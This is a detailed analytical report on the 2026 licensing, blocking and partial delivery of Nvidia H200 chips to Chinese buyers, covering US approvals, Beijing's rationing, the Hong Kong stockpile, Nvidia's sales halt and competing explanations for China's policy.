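| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and subsidiaries | 948,950 | 75,000 | 8 per cent |
| Tencent and subsidiaries | At least 445,000 | 150,000 | At most 34 per cent |
| All buyers in China | 3,444,160 | 879,868 | 26 per cent |

The figure for Alibaba's request comes from Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026). Caixin reports that Tencent requested 150,000 chips, which conflicts with Nvidia's single application for 445,000. Perhaps Nvidia withdrew that application, or Caixin repeated the approved number as the requested one.

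The requests almost certainly overstate demand. Alibaba had reportedly been ready to order a little over 200,000 H200s, less than a quarter of the number requested on its behalf. Several distributors may have applied to supply the same order, in which case BIS counted the same chips several times. Some of the unapproved requests may also have still been pending on 11 May, so the table does not show that BIS refused three-quarters of all requests.

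Tencent's 150,000 chips are exactly twice the 75,000-chip limit Reuters reported. BIS may have applied the limit separately to Tencent's subsidiaries, or half the chips may have been AMD's. Either way, the three internet companies' licences may have covered somewhat more than the 225,000 chips that the reported limit implies.

Critics thought BIS had been too generous. The four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies accounted for about 31 per cent of the approved total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to AsiaOne. McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", although the records show only approvals. The Commerce Department replied that it was following the January rule. Nvidia said its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

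The House Foreign Affairs Committee also objected to some of the intermediaries on Nvidia's applications, calling them "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Its documents cite public reports about the risk of three of them diverting chips. Those reports are a reason for BIS to investigate the three, but not evidence that they diverted any licensed H200s.

### Pressure on the licensing staff

In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff "in recent months" to speed up approvals of H200 sales, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026), two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

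In a story published in November, "in recent months" most naturally refers to the summer and autumn, after BIS had approved the 21 applications, so the story is less useful for explaining the spring. If Kessler was already pressing staff before May, BIS's leadership probably did not cause the American delay, although the State Department or the dispute with Nvidia still could have.

The Commerce Department's chair can approve a licence over another department's objection, and the other department can appeal, so such an approval is not necessarily improper. But it is relevant to how carefully officials weighed the risks. In written testimony in July, Kessler criticised earlier administrations for licences that were "rubber-stamped, even for sensitive technologies".

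### Trump's visit to Beijing

Trump had planned to visit China in April but went in May, and Huang travelled with him to push the H200 deal forward. The United States had already licensed about ten buyers, so Nvidia mainly needed the visit to secure China's permission for them to take delivery.

TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026), published on 15 May, described the chips as caught between American rules and Beijing's security concerns. In July Beijing was reportedly still withholding permission, though it planned to allow limited purchases. The summit may have contributed to that plan, but it had taken place two months earlier, and other pressures could have persuaded Chinese officials in the meantime.

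Washington's terms were one obstacle. Washington could have eased Beijing's reported fear of tampering by no longer routing the chips through the United States, but it would have lost the tariff. Even in May, Beijing was therefore not solely responsible, because it was refusing the chips partly over those terms. Companies that might have accepted the terms were not free to do so, given Beijing's reported guidance.

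The Trump administration was avoiding new restrictions that might upset relations with Beijing. Under the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in October 2025, it had postponed for a year the "affiliates rule", which would limit exports to thousands of Chinese companies. In April Lutnick appeared to back away from his pledge to reimpose the rule in November, calling it "part of the balance of that full trade agreement", according to The Standard. In June the administration also held off blacklisting DeepSeek. These decisions left Nvidia's licences in place but did not persuade Beijing to admit the chips.

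### "Minimal exports" by 14 July

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that shipments had begun, but that there had been only "minimal exports". This was the first official confirmation that any licensed chips had left the United States. The hearing was about his agency's budget, and his written testimony did not mention the H200.

Kessler did not give a number in public. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as saying there had been "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" and calling the quantity "trivial". "Equivalents" presumably covers AMD's chips as well. His description also covered Hong Kong, so Nvidia did not yet have a large stock of licensed chips waiting there. According to AsiaOne, Kessler said the department had given Congress a confidential list of the applications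 and their status.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department had not added any Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Kessler replied that enforcing existing restrictions was important.

On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported that BIS had recently approved sales of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to three more Chinese companies, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. By then a shortage of American licences could not explain why so few H200s had shipped. Even the few that Kessler mentioned may not have cleared Chinese customs.

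## Small deliveries, the Hong Kong stockpile and Nvidia's halt

In May 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that the H200 had yet to bring in any revenue from China and that she was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country". Beijing began to relax its position in July. The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported on 8 July that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some H200s. According to The Straits Times, officials were still working out how many chips to allow, and the total might be less than 200,000.

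The July limit was much tighter than the January approvals, which reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission for more than 400,000 chips in total. A larger group would now share fewer than half as many. Since each company had to say how many chips it needed and why, officials could also cut individual requests. A Chinese embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying only that the country's position on American chip exports had been consistent.

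### Nvidia chips for training, Chinese chips for inference

The Information reported that the permissions were for training AI models and that Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from November. This split matched the strengths of Huawei's chips, which had done better at inference than at training.

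A rule about how chips are used is harder to enforce than one about how many are imported. Customs can count chips at the border, but a company can quickly switch an H200 from training models to serving users, and officials would depend on the company to tell them. Training also now includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers and developers adjust it to favour the better ones. The preference for training may have mattered mostly when companies applied, since a company that wanted H200s to run a chatbot would have had a weak case.

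If companies used 200,000 H200s only for training and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train Grok 4. But at least three competing companies would share the chips, and a third of them could do only about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time.

### The first 20,000 chips

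On 18 August the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. A few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Reuters' summary of the report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

At $27,000 a chip, each company's batch would have cost about $270 million. Under the same assumptions as before, 10,000 H200s could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is roughly nine times the compute DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, but about 6 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4's training. A batch of this size is useful for research and for training medium-sized models, but much too small for a frontier training run.

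China's state planner, the NDRC, had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In January, Reuters' sources had said that two ministries granted the approvals and the NDRC only decided the conditions. Either the NDRC had since taken over the decision, or its power over the conditions had always let it block purchases.

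### Why most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland

The United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, the Financial Times reported, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside mainland China. Regulators told the companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

The size of the American allowance is uncertain, because Reuters had reported a lower figure in May, 75,000 chips per customer. BIS may have raised the limit over the summer, or the two news organisations' sources may have counted subsidiaries differently. Neither figure matches the licensing records, which show that Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips by 11 May. By any of these figures, the 10,000 chips that reached the mainland were a small share of what was allowed, at 13 per cent of the lower figure, 10 per cent of the higher one and 7 per cent of Tencent's total.

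American rules helped make Hong Kong the obvious place for the rest, because a licence for a Chinese buyer can cover the city, while BIS still presumed it would deny licences for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. But that route may not have been completely closed, because The Straits Times links to a story from around July about US senators criticising Trump for letting AI chips go to Chinese companies' overseas units.

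Storing H200s in Hong Kong is much easier than running them there. Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that the city "can't power them". A buyer with 90,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, including cooling, assuming the same power per chip as the earlier estimate for 400,000. Ten such buyers would need 1.4 gigawatts. The city's peak electricity demand is only around 10 gigawatts, and land for data centres is scarce. A few companies could probably find room for some of their chips, but not all of them could do so quickly.

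A company that found data-centre power in Hong Kong could use the chips almost as if they were on the mainland. Its engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen could run training jobs remotely, although Chinese rules on moving personal data out of the mainland might limit what they could train on. Beijing's rule would mostly affect such a company's costs and convenience, but for one that could not find a data centre, it had nearly the same effect as a ban.

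### About 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Three people said China had let in some chips in recent months, and one of them said several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Beijing had not approved large imports. AsiaOne reported that the industry ministry (MIIT), the NDRC, the Hong Kong government, Nvidia, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond to requests for comment.

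The report supports the Financial Times' account of the August deliveries, because it gives the same number per company and adds more recipients. The size of the stockpile is less well supported, since it comes from two people whom Reuters did not describe further. It is consistent with US export approvals, because BIS had approved the export of 879,868 chips by May, and Nvidia could legally have sent 600,000 to Hong Kong if most of those were H200s.

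Even if Beijing had allowed in the full 200,000 chips under its July limit, and all of them had come from the Hong Kong stockpile, about 400,000 would have remained there.

Three people told Reuters that small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they gave no numbers. It is unclear whether these chips came from the Hong Kong stockpile or from other countries. A middleman who carries a licensed H200 across the border without declaring it breaks Chinese customs law, and the transfer may also breach the American licence if the chip goes to a buyer other than the one licensed.

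### What an H200 cost on the unofficial market

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. That implies a previous price of about 2 million yuan, which fits the 1.75 million that Reuters reported for a grey-market module in December 2025 and the 2.3 million that the South China Morning Post reported for a server in January.

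The new price comes to 750,000 yuan a chip, including a share of the server. Nvidia's reported price for Chinese customers was 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight, or 187,500 a chip. The rest of the server accounts for some of the difference, and a memory shortage that raised computer prices in 2026 may account for some more. Even so, anyone who could get an H200 from Hong Kong into Shenzhen might sell it for several times what Nvidia charged.

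The 6 million yuan was an asking price, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that it does not confirm a sale. The same article cites a university procurement result from 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, more than twice Nvidia's price but well below 750,000. The university was buying separate cards, so it may have been getting the slower NVL version, which fits into ordinary servers. A buyer with a public budget may also have had better terms than one who needed a whole server at once.

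Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, about 3.3 times the price of an eight-chip H200 server. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many calculations per second as an H200, so if the Blackwell servers also held eight chips, buyers were being asked to pay over 40 per cent more for the same computing speed. Part of that premium presumably covers the greater risk of smuggling Blackwell chips, and part reflects their lower power consumption per calculation and their support for 4-bit arithmetic.

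### Three million weaker cards

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had meanwhile ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with American export limits. The combined list price exceeded $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 a card. Large buyers usually negotiate discounts, so the companies may have paid less.

The same money would have bought about 1.3 million H200s at $27,000 each, far more than the three companies received. An H200 would be much better for training, but a company that needs computing power soon has good reason to order a weaker product that Nvidia can sell without a special licence.

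Beijing's attitude to these orders is less clear. In September 2025 the internet regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. The November Reuters story does not say whether officials had approved the RTX Pro 5500, or how many cards Nvidia had delivered. If the companies wanted the cards for inference, the most likely use for a weaker card, they were buying Nvidia products for work that Beijing had wanted Chinese chips to do.

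### Nvidia's $2.4 billion and its halt

On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told investors that Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to Chinese data centres were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. She then said that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne. The sales figure is the best evidence of how large the trade became, because it comes from Nvidia itself.

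Licensed Hopper products made up about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Their sales were about half the $4.6 billion that the H20 brought in during its last quarter before the American restrictions of April 2025. The US government could have collected up to $600 million from its 25 per cent tariff if importers declared the chips at their selling price.

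In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales accounted for nearly a third of the difference. Kress left these sales out of the next forecast too, but this time she also said that shipments had stopped. The omission alone would have meant little, because Nvidia had just made such sales in a quarter for which it had forecast none.

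### Why the revenue does not match the stockpile

At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 H200s, less than a sixth of the number that Reuters' sources placed in Hong Kong:

| | Chips | Value at $27,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Implied by Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales, July to October | At most about 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
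| Held by Nvidia in August, according to Tom's Hardware | About 500,000 | $13.5 billion |
| In Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters' sources | About 600,000 | $16.2 billion |

At that price, 89,000 chips is the maximum. The actual number could be lower because Kress spoke of Hopper products, which could include H20s or other equipment, and Nvidia may have raised its price as the unofficial market did. If five internet companies received 10,000 chips each, about 39,000 would be left for Hong Kong.

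A lower price cannot explain the gap. For the revenue to cover 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have had to sell them for $4,000 each, while sellers on the mainland were asking many times more. Sales in other quarters do not explain much of it either. In May, Kress had reported no Chinese revenue from the H200, and the head of BIS called exports "trivial" on 14 July, less than two weeks before the quarter in question began. Reuters' story appeared only 12 days after that quarter ended.

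Nvidia probably still owned most of the chips. A company normally counts a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia would record no revenue from chips in its own warehouses or held for it by a distributor. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Adding the chips it sold over the following months gives a total close to 600,000. The match may be a coincidence, because some of the chips it sold had gone to the mainland and Tom's Hardware did not say the 500,000 were in Hong Kong.

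The customers may also have taken the chips with a right to return them if Beijing refused the import. Nvidia would then have to wait before recording the revenue. Such terms would fit the company's assurance in January that customers would not have to pay for chips they did not receive.

The American tariff is a reason to doubt that so many unsold chips were in Hong Kong. To qualify for case-by-case review, the chips would first have had to pass through the United States, where the importer would owe about $4 billion on 600,000 chips at the selling price. Nvidia would have taken a considerable risk by paying that before it knew whether Beijing would let the chips in. The sources may have counted chips that were still in Taiwan or the United States but meant for Hong Kong. Unlicensed H200s from other countries could also account for some of the stockpile, but hardly for half a million chips.

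Whoever owned the chips stood to lose a lot if they were never delivered. Nvidia's accounts suggest it had not written off a stock of that size by 25 October. If the 600,000 chips cost it a quarter of their selling price, in line with its overall margins, writing them off would have cost about $4 billion and lowered its gross margin by roughly 3.5 percentage points. The margin fell by only 0.2 points, from 75.0 to 74.8 per cent. Nvidia may have expected to sell the chips eventually, in China or elsewhere, or it may have owned fewer than the reports suggest.

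### Possible reasons for the halt

Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether the halt was permanent. She also did not say when the last shipment left, so Nvidia may have stopped before Huang resigned.

Nvidia had sufficient commercial reason to stop sending H200s to Hong Kong because hundreds of thousands were already there. The stockpile is a weaker explanation for why Kress expected no further revenue, since Nvidia could still have sold chips from it if Beijing had continued to admit a few batches of 10,000. She may have been cautious, as she had been in earlier forecasts.

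The US government also issued new export rules on 16 November, the day before the earnings call, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) mentions both the halt and tighter American curbs in its headline, but gives no evidence that one caused the other. If the new rules had cancelled Nvidia's licences, Kress would have had good reason to say so, since Nvidia had promptly told investors about the H20 restriction in April 2025. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) treats the American permission as still in place.

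Nvidia's board also had reasons to be cautious. The company's Chinese sales came under closer scrutiny after revelations about Huang's personal life, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026). On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, the board's newly appointed chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Under that pressure, directors could easily have decided that 2 per cent of data-centre revenue was not worth a fight with Congress.

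H200s could still reach the mainland despite Nvidia's halt. American rules treat a chip in Hong Kong as already exported to China, so a licensed buyer with chips there mainly needs Beijing's permission to bring them across the border. If Chinese officials approved larger imports, companies could draw on the stockpile for some time without a new shipment from Nvidia.

### The position in early December

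Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned over reports about his personal conduct, including a reported relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset.

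Huang testified before a Senate committee on 3 December. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Reuters' sources had described indirect shipments of the H200 a month earlier, but Huang's remark was about Nvidia's products in general and does not show that anyone had diverted licensed H200s. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Lawmakers indicated that their investigation would continue.

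Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, was back in charge after his return. But by 5 December there was no sign that Nvidia had resumed H200 shipments or that Beijing had approved imports large enough to empty the warehouses in Hong Kong.

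## Explanations for the block and the approval

Chinese officials did not explain why they stopped the H200 in mid-January 2026, even to the companies they instructed, and they have not explained the approvals, so every account of their motives is an inference. On the day of the stop, Reuters reporters named three possibilities in a story carried by The Standard: Beijing might want a ban so that Chinese chipmakers could flourish, it might still be "chewing over restrictions", or it might be bargaining with Washington. Other accounts point to a fear of relying on American chips or of hidden functions in them. It is also possible that Beijing never changed its mind and held the chips back only while it built a system to ration them.

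### What officials and state media said

The foreign ministry first commented on 9 December 2025, the day after Trump announced the sales. A spokesperson said China had always advocated "mutual benefit" through cooperation with the United States, according to *美方政策出现转向,中方强调互利共赢,美国批准高性能芯片对华出口*, by 倪 and 丁 in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The Chinese embassy in Washington used almost the same words in July 2026, according to The Straits Times. Between the two statements, Beijing had discouraged orders, blocked the chip, approved some purchases and then left the buyers waiting, so its motives can't be inferred from the phrase.

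State media said more, but mostly about American motives. The Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily group, published an editorial in English as *US' conditional sales of H200 AI chips mirror China's technological self-reliance* (2026). The Chinese original went online shortly before 11 p.m. on 14 January, more than three hours after Deutsche Welle published Reuters' news of the customs stop in Chinese. The editorial does not mention the stop, and notes that Beijing had not formally responded to the American rule. It calls the American terms discriminatory and argues that Washington wants to slow China's work on advanced chips by selling it second-best ones. But it also describes Washington's permission for the sales as a major adjustment and does not urge companies to refuse the chips.

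The newspaper interviewed two Chinese analysts the same day for *施加种种限制,暴露“防华”心态* (李 and 李, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said the United States wanted China's money while holding back its best chips and making insulting demands, which China could not accept. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, called the American decision a compromise. She said American officials had learned that a complete ban pushed Chinese chipmakers to improve faster. The article does not quote either analyst on why China had blocked the chip.

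On 27 January, a day before Reuters reported the approvals, the state magazine Beijing Review published *Why U.S. chip policy on China is flawed and unstable* (2026), which suggests that China might not need "a flood of foreign products". The article is poor evidence of official thinking because Anthony Moretti, an American academic, wrote it in his own name. Its suggestion is also consistent with limited imports.

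### Protecting the market for Chinese chips

The most common explanation is that Beijing wanted to keep customers for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers. The Information wrote in July that Beijing had withheld permission "out of protection for domestic chipmakers", though it gave no source for the motive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators much the same in April. Wang and Delach found Chinese commentators arguing that H200s would deprive Chinese chipmakers of market scale, experience and user feedback when they needed them most.

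January 2026 was a sensitive time for those companies. According to Caixin Global's *US eases restrictions on Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026), several had gained market share while the United States restricted Nvidia's chip exports. Cambricon's share price had risen by more than 500 per cent since September 2024, and its competitor Iluvatar CoreX had just listed in Hong Kong. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s.

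American and Chinese analysts also broadly agree that restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. *Export Controls*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency, which is close to Xiao's view. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended H200 sales by arguing that they would discourage Chinese competitors from trying harder to catch up. If he was right, Beijing could keep its chipmakers under pressure to catch up by blocking chips that Washington now allowed Nvidia to sell.

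This explanation fits the reported conditions very well. A government protecting its chipmakers would ask buyers why Chinese chips were not good enough, require them to buy some Chinese chips as well, and reserve inference for Chinese processors. Officials had reportedly proposed or adopted all three measures by July.

It is less clear that Chinese chipmakers needed such a strict block. Two million H200s would cost $54 billion, enough to buy three million Chinese chips at the $18,000 each assumed earlier. That is twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If Beijing had admitted 400,000 H200s and refused the rest, buyers would still have had enough money left for 2.4 million Chinese chips, far more than Huawei could supply. Cao's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei* cites analysts who also expected demand to leave room for both American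 and Chinese chips.

The result depends on how firm the orders were. If real demand was only one million H200s, as the Financial Times' report suggests, admitting 400,000 would leave customers enough money to buy 900,000 Chinese chips. Huawei would then have to find other buyers for some of its output. Even so, limiting Nvidia to about 10,000 chips per company, as Beijing did in August, seems excessive if the aim was only to protect Huawei's sales for the year.

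Protecting Chinese software is a better argument for strict limits. Chinese training software is weak partly because few leading developers depend on it, and a company with enough H200s has little reason to help fix it. But by that reasoning, Beijing should have kept H200s away from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek above all, because they are the customers best able to find and repair faults. Instead, it gave them priority and steered smaller companies towards Chinese chips.

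James concluded in August that it was already too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had cornered the market. If so, the block helped Chinese chipmakers, but it would have done so whatever the officials' motive was.

### Gaining leverage over Washington

Trump wanted the sales to go ahead, and officials expected him to visit Beijing in April. Reva Goujon, a strategist at the research firm Rhodium Group, told Reuters in January that Beijing was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get" on technology controls. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Beijing believed the United States was "desperate to sell AI chips to China" and would make concessions in return for import approvals.

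Beijing had some reason to expect the block to work as leverage. The United States had restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, during a trade truce. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* called that reversal an "implicit acknowledgement of the efficacy of China's coercive leverage". An unpublished block would also be useful in negotiations because officials could easily lift it.

This explanation fits the stop but does not fit later events well. A government using the chips as leverage would normally keep blocking them until it got something in return. Beijing approved purchases about two weeks after the stop and about two months before the planned visit, with no known American concession in between. The State Department was pressing for tougher licence terms at the time. Trump's visit eventually took place in May, but Beijing still had not admitted a large number of chips by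 November.

No source has reported a specific Chinese demand in exchange for H200 imports. The Trump administration avoided new restrictions on Chinese companies during the spring, which Beijing may have counted as a concession, but no source has connected this to the imports. Leverage over Washington also does not explain why Beijing favoured developers of large models or preferred that the chips be used for training rather than inference, since Washington would presumably care more about how many chips were sold.

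The refusal may also have put less pressure on Washington than McGuire supposed. It cost Nvidia sales and the US government tariff revenue, but it also helped Lutnick defend the policy against senators who opposed the trade. Leverage was quite likely a side benefit for Beijing, but it is hard to see it as the main reason for eleven months of restrictions.

### Fear of dependence and of hidden functions

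American supporters of the sales gave Beijing a good reason to refuse them. Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued, according to Wang and Delach, that exports would make Chinese companies dependent on American software for a long time. In July 2025, a People's Daily interview warned that Nvidia uses its CUDA platform to lock in customers. The United States had also halted H20 sales that April, which showed how suddenly supplies could stop.

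Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made a similar point in an interview published about a week before the block (倪 and 文, *美政府“放行”后,外媒议论英伟达H200在华销售前景*, 2026). He said the United States kept switching between lifting restrictions and applying pressure, so Chinese users could not tell what it really intended. He said China should stay alert and not waver in making advanced chips at home. Reuters gave the same motive in November, writing that the chips stored in Hong Kong reflected "Beijing's reluctance to increase reliance on US technology" (AsiaOne).

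If the United States cut off supply, H200s that a company already had would keep working for years, though repairs and software updates might become harder to get. A cut-off would do more harm to plans that depend on further deliveries. A company that trains one model on 10,000 H200s can train the next on other chips, but a service that runs on H200s needs more of them as it grows. If Beijing fears dependence, we would therefore expect it to want a limited number of Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference, which is roughly what it reportedly wanted in July. The same fear would give Beijing a reason to make H200 buyers purchase Chinese chips too, since they would then keep their code working on both.

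Another concern was hidden functions in the chips. Bloomberg's July story in The Straits Times says that Beijing cited cybersecurity risks from American chips. The American rule probably made these risks worse, because every licensed H200 had to go through the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions, H200 cleared for China under tight controls* explains that this route lets American inspectors trace the chips, and that Nvidia has introduced optional software for verifying a chip's location. This software makes the Chinese internet regulator's earlier complaint about tracking seem more plausible, although optional software is not a backdoor.

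Security concerns explain why Beijing planned to keep H200s from the military, government agencies and critical infrastructure, but they explain the stop and approval much less well. According to 倪 and 文, Western newspapers had reported in December that Beijing might investigate the chip's security before admitting it. But nobody has reported a completed review, a test result or a new assurance from Nvidia in the two weeks between the stop and the approval. The internet regulator, which led the campaign against the H20, is also missing from accounts of the H200 decisions. If officials believed the chips contained backdoors, ByteDance and Tencent would be strange companies to approve first, because they hold personal data on hundreds of millions of people.

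The United States has since given Beijing more reason to worry about supply. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). The Global Times warned on 24 November that Huang's return to Nvidia did not mean Washington would relax its controls. These events came too late to explain Beijing's decisions in January or August, but they make a large approval less likely now.

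### Agencies that disagreed or had not decided

Beijing may not have had a settled policy in January. In December, Trivium China had described officials as struggling with the decision. It was still unsure what they had decided when it published *Will China block H200 imports or not* (2026) on 15 January, the day after the block was reported.

The industry ministry (MIIT) is responsible for Chinese chipmakers and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) for talks with Washington, so their interests differed. Chinese commentators also disagreed. Wang and Delach cite Securities Times, a financial newspaper, for the view that chips like the H100 and H200 are still better for heavy training, while Economic Daily and People's Daily emphasised Chinese alternatives more. Even Wei, who represents the chip industry, told the Global Times that a "reasonable flow" of high-end computing power would help AI research.

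There is good evidence that officials had not finished deciding. Reuters' sources said so when they described the conditions for all four approved companies, and Nikkei Asia reported in mid-January that the government was still writing purchase rules. An unfinished decision would also explain why Beijing approved 400,000 chips and then did not let the buyers have them. The government would have had no reason to approve so many if it were committed to keeping the H200 out, and it should have been able to let the deliveries through if its system of limits were finished.

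The evidence of disagreement between Chinese agencies is much weaker. No source has described one, whereas the Financial Times reported that the US State and Commerce departments disagreed over the licences. MIIT and MOFCOM may have approved the purchases and left the terms to the state planner (NDRC) because that was how the agencies divided the work. The long wait until July is the best sign of a deadlock, but officials could also have been waiting to see how quickly Huawei's production grew.

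The explanation that officials were divided is also hard to disprove. Divided officials could produce almost any sequence of tightening and loosening, and a settled policy would look similarly confused in news reports if each source knew only part of it.

### A ration rather than a reversal

On 9 December, five weeks before the block, Semafor's *China to allow limited imports of advanced Nvidia chip* (2025) reported that Beijing was set to allow limited H200 imports, perhaps through an approval process. By the end of December, press reports had described nearly everything officials later asked for, including explanations from buyers and required purchases of Chinese chips. On 8 January, Bloomberg still expected approvals within the quarter.

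On this reading, Beijing stopped the chips to control how they came in. The American rule was about to make licences available, and Nvidia had 700,000 chips in stock. If customs had done nothing, companies could have imported a large number before officials settled on a limit. The Decoder thought officials had left "necessary" undefined so they could monitor the progress of Chinese AI models and adjust the restrictions.

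Analysts in Europe and China have described the policy as a compromise. Wendy Chang of MERICS called the January approvals "a reality check" for China's AI chip ambitions and expected Beijing to keep balancing advanced AI against the switch to Chinese chips. In July, analysts told the South China Morning Post that the planned purchases were a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers developed better products, according to Feng.

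Rationing fits the timing of both the block and the approval, the choice of buyers, and the small deliveries. A government with few chips to distribute would give them to the companies that could do the most with them, which are the developers of the largest models.

The severity of the January instruction is harder to explain. Beijing had already asked companies to pause their orders, which should have been enough if officials only needed time. They may have feared that companies would ignore the pause once American licences were available, but no source says so. The quantities are also odd for a planned ration. They shrank from 400,000 approved chips in January to a possible total below 200,000 in July, and by November only about 10,000 had reached each of several companies. Delays in Washington explain some of the gap in early 2026, but little of it by the summer.

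Rationing is also only a way to limit imports, so officials must have had a reason to want fewer chips than companies were ready to buy. They most likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or avoid depending on foreign chips, so the rationing explanation is incomplete without at least one of those two.

### How well each explanation fits

| Explanation | Timing in January | Choice of buyers | Conditions | Small deliveries |
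|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Fits the stop but not the quick approval | Fits poorly, since the most useful customers came first | Fits very well | Fits |
| Leverage over Washington | Fits the stop, but the approval followed no known concession | Predicts nothing | Predicts nothing | Fits poorly after the May summit |
| Fear of dependence | Fits the stop but not the quick approval | Predicts little | Fits well | Fits |
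| Fear of hidden functions | No known security review explains the approval | Fits the exclusion of state bodies but not the companies approved | Fits in part | Fits |
| Disagreement or an unfinished decision | Fits | Predicts nothing | Fits, since the terms stayed open for months | Fits |
| Rationing | Fits the stop and the approval | Fits | Fits | Fits, but not the shrinking quantities |

The small deliveries get too much attention as evidence of motive, since they would be expected under nearly every explanation. Reuters read the Hong Kong stockpile as a sign of reluctance to rely on American technology, but Beijing would also have left the chips there if it were protecting Huawei or had not agreed on how many to allow in. The block itself doesn't help identify the motive either, because officials with any of these motives would have wanted to act before licensed chips could arrive.

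The planned exclusion of state-owned companies also has more than one possible explanation. It would keep sensitive data off foreign chips, and it would reserve for Huawei the customers that the government can most easily direct.

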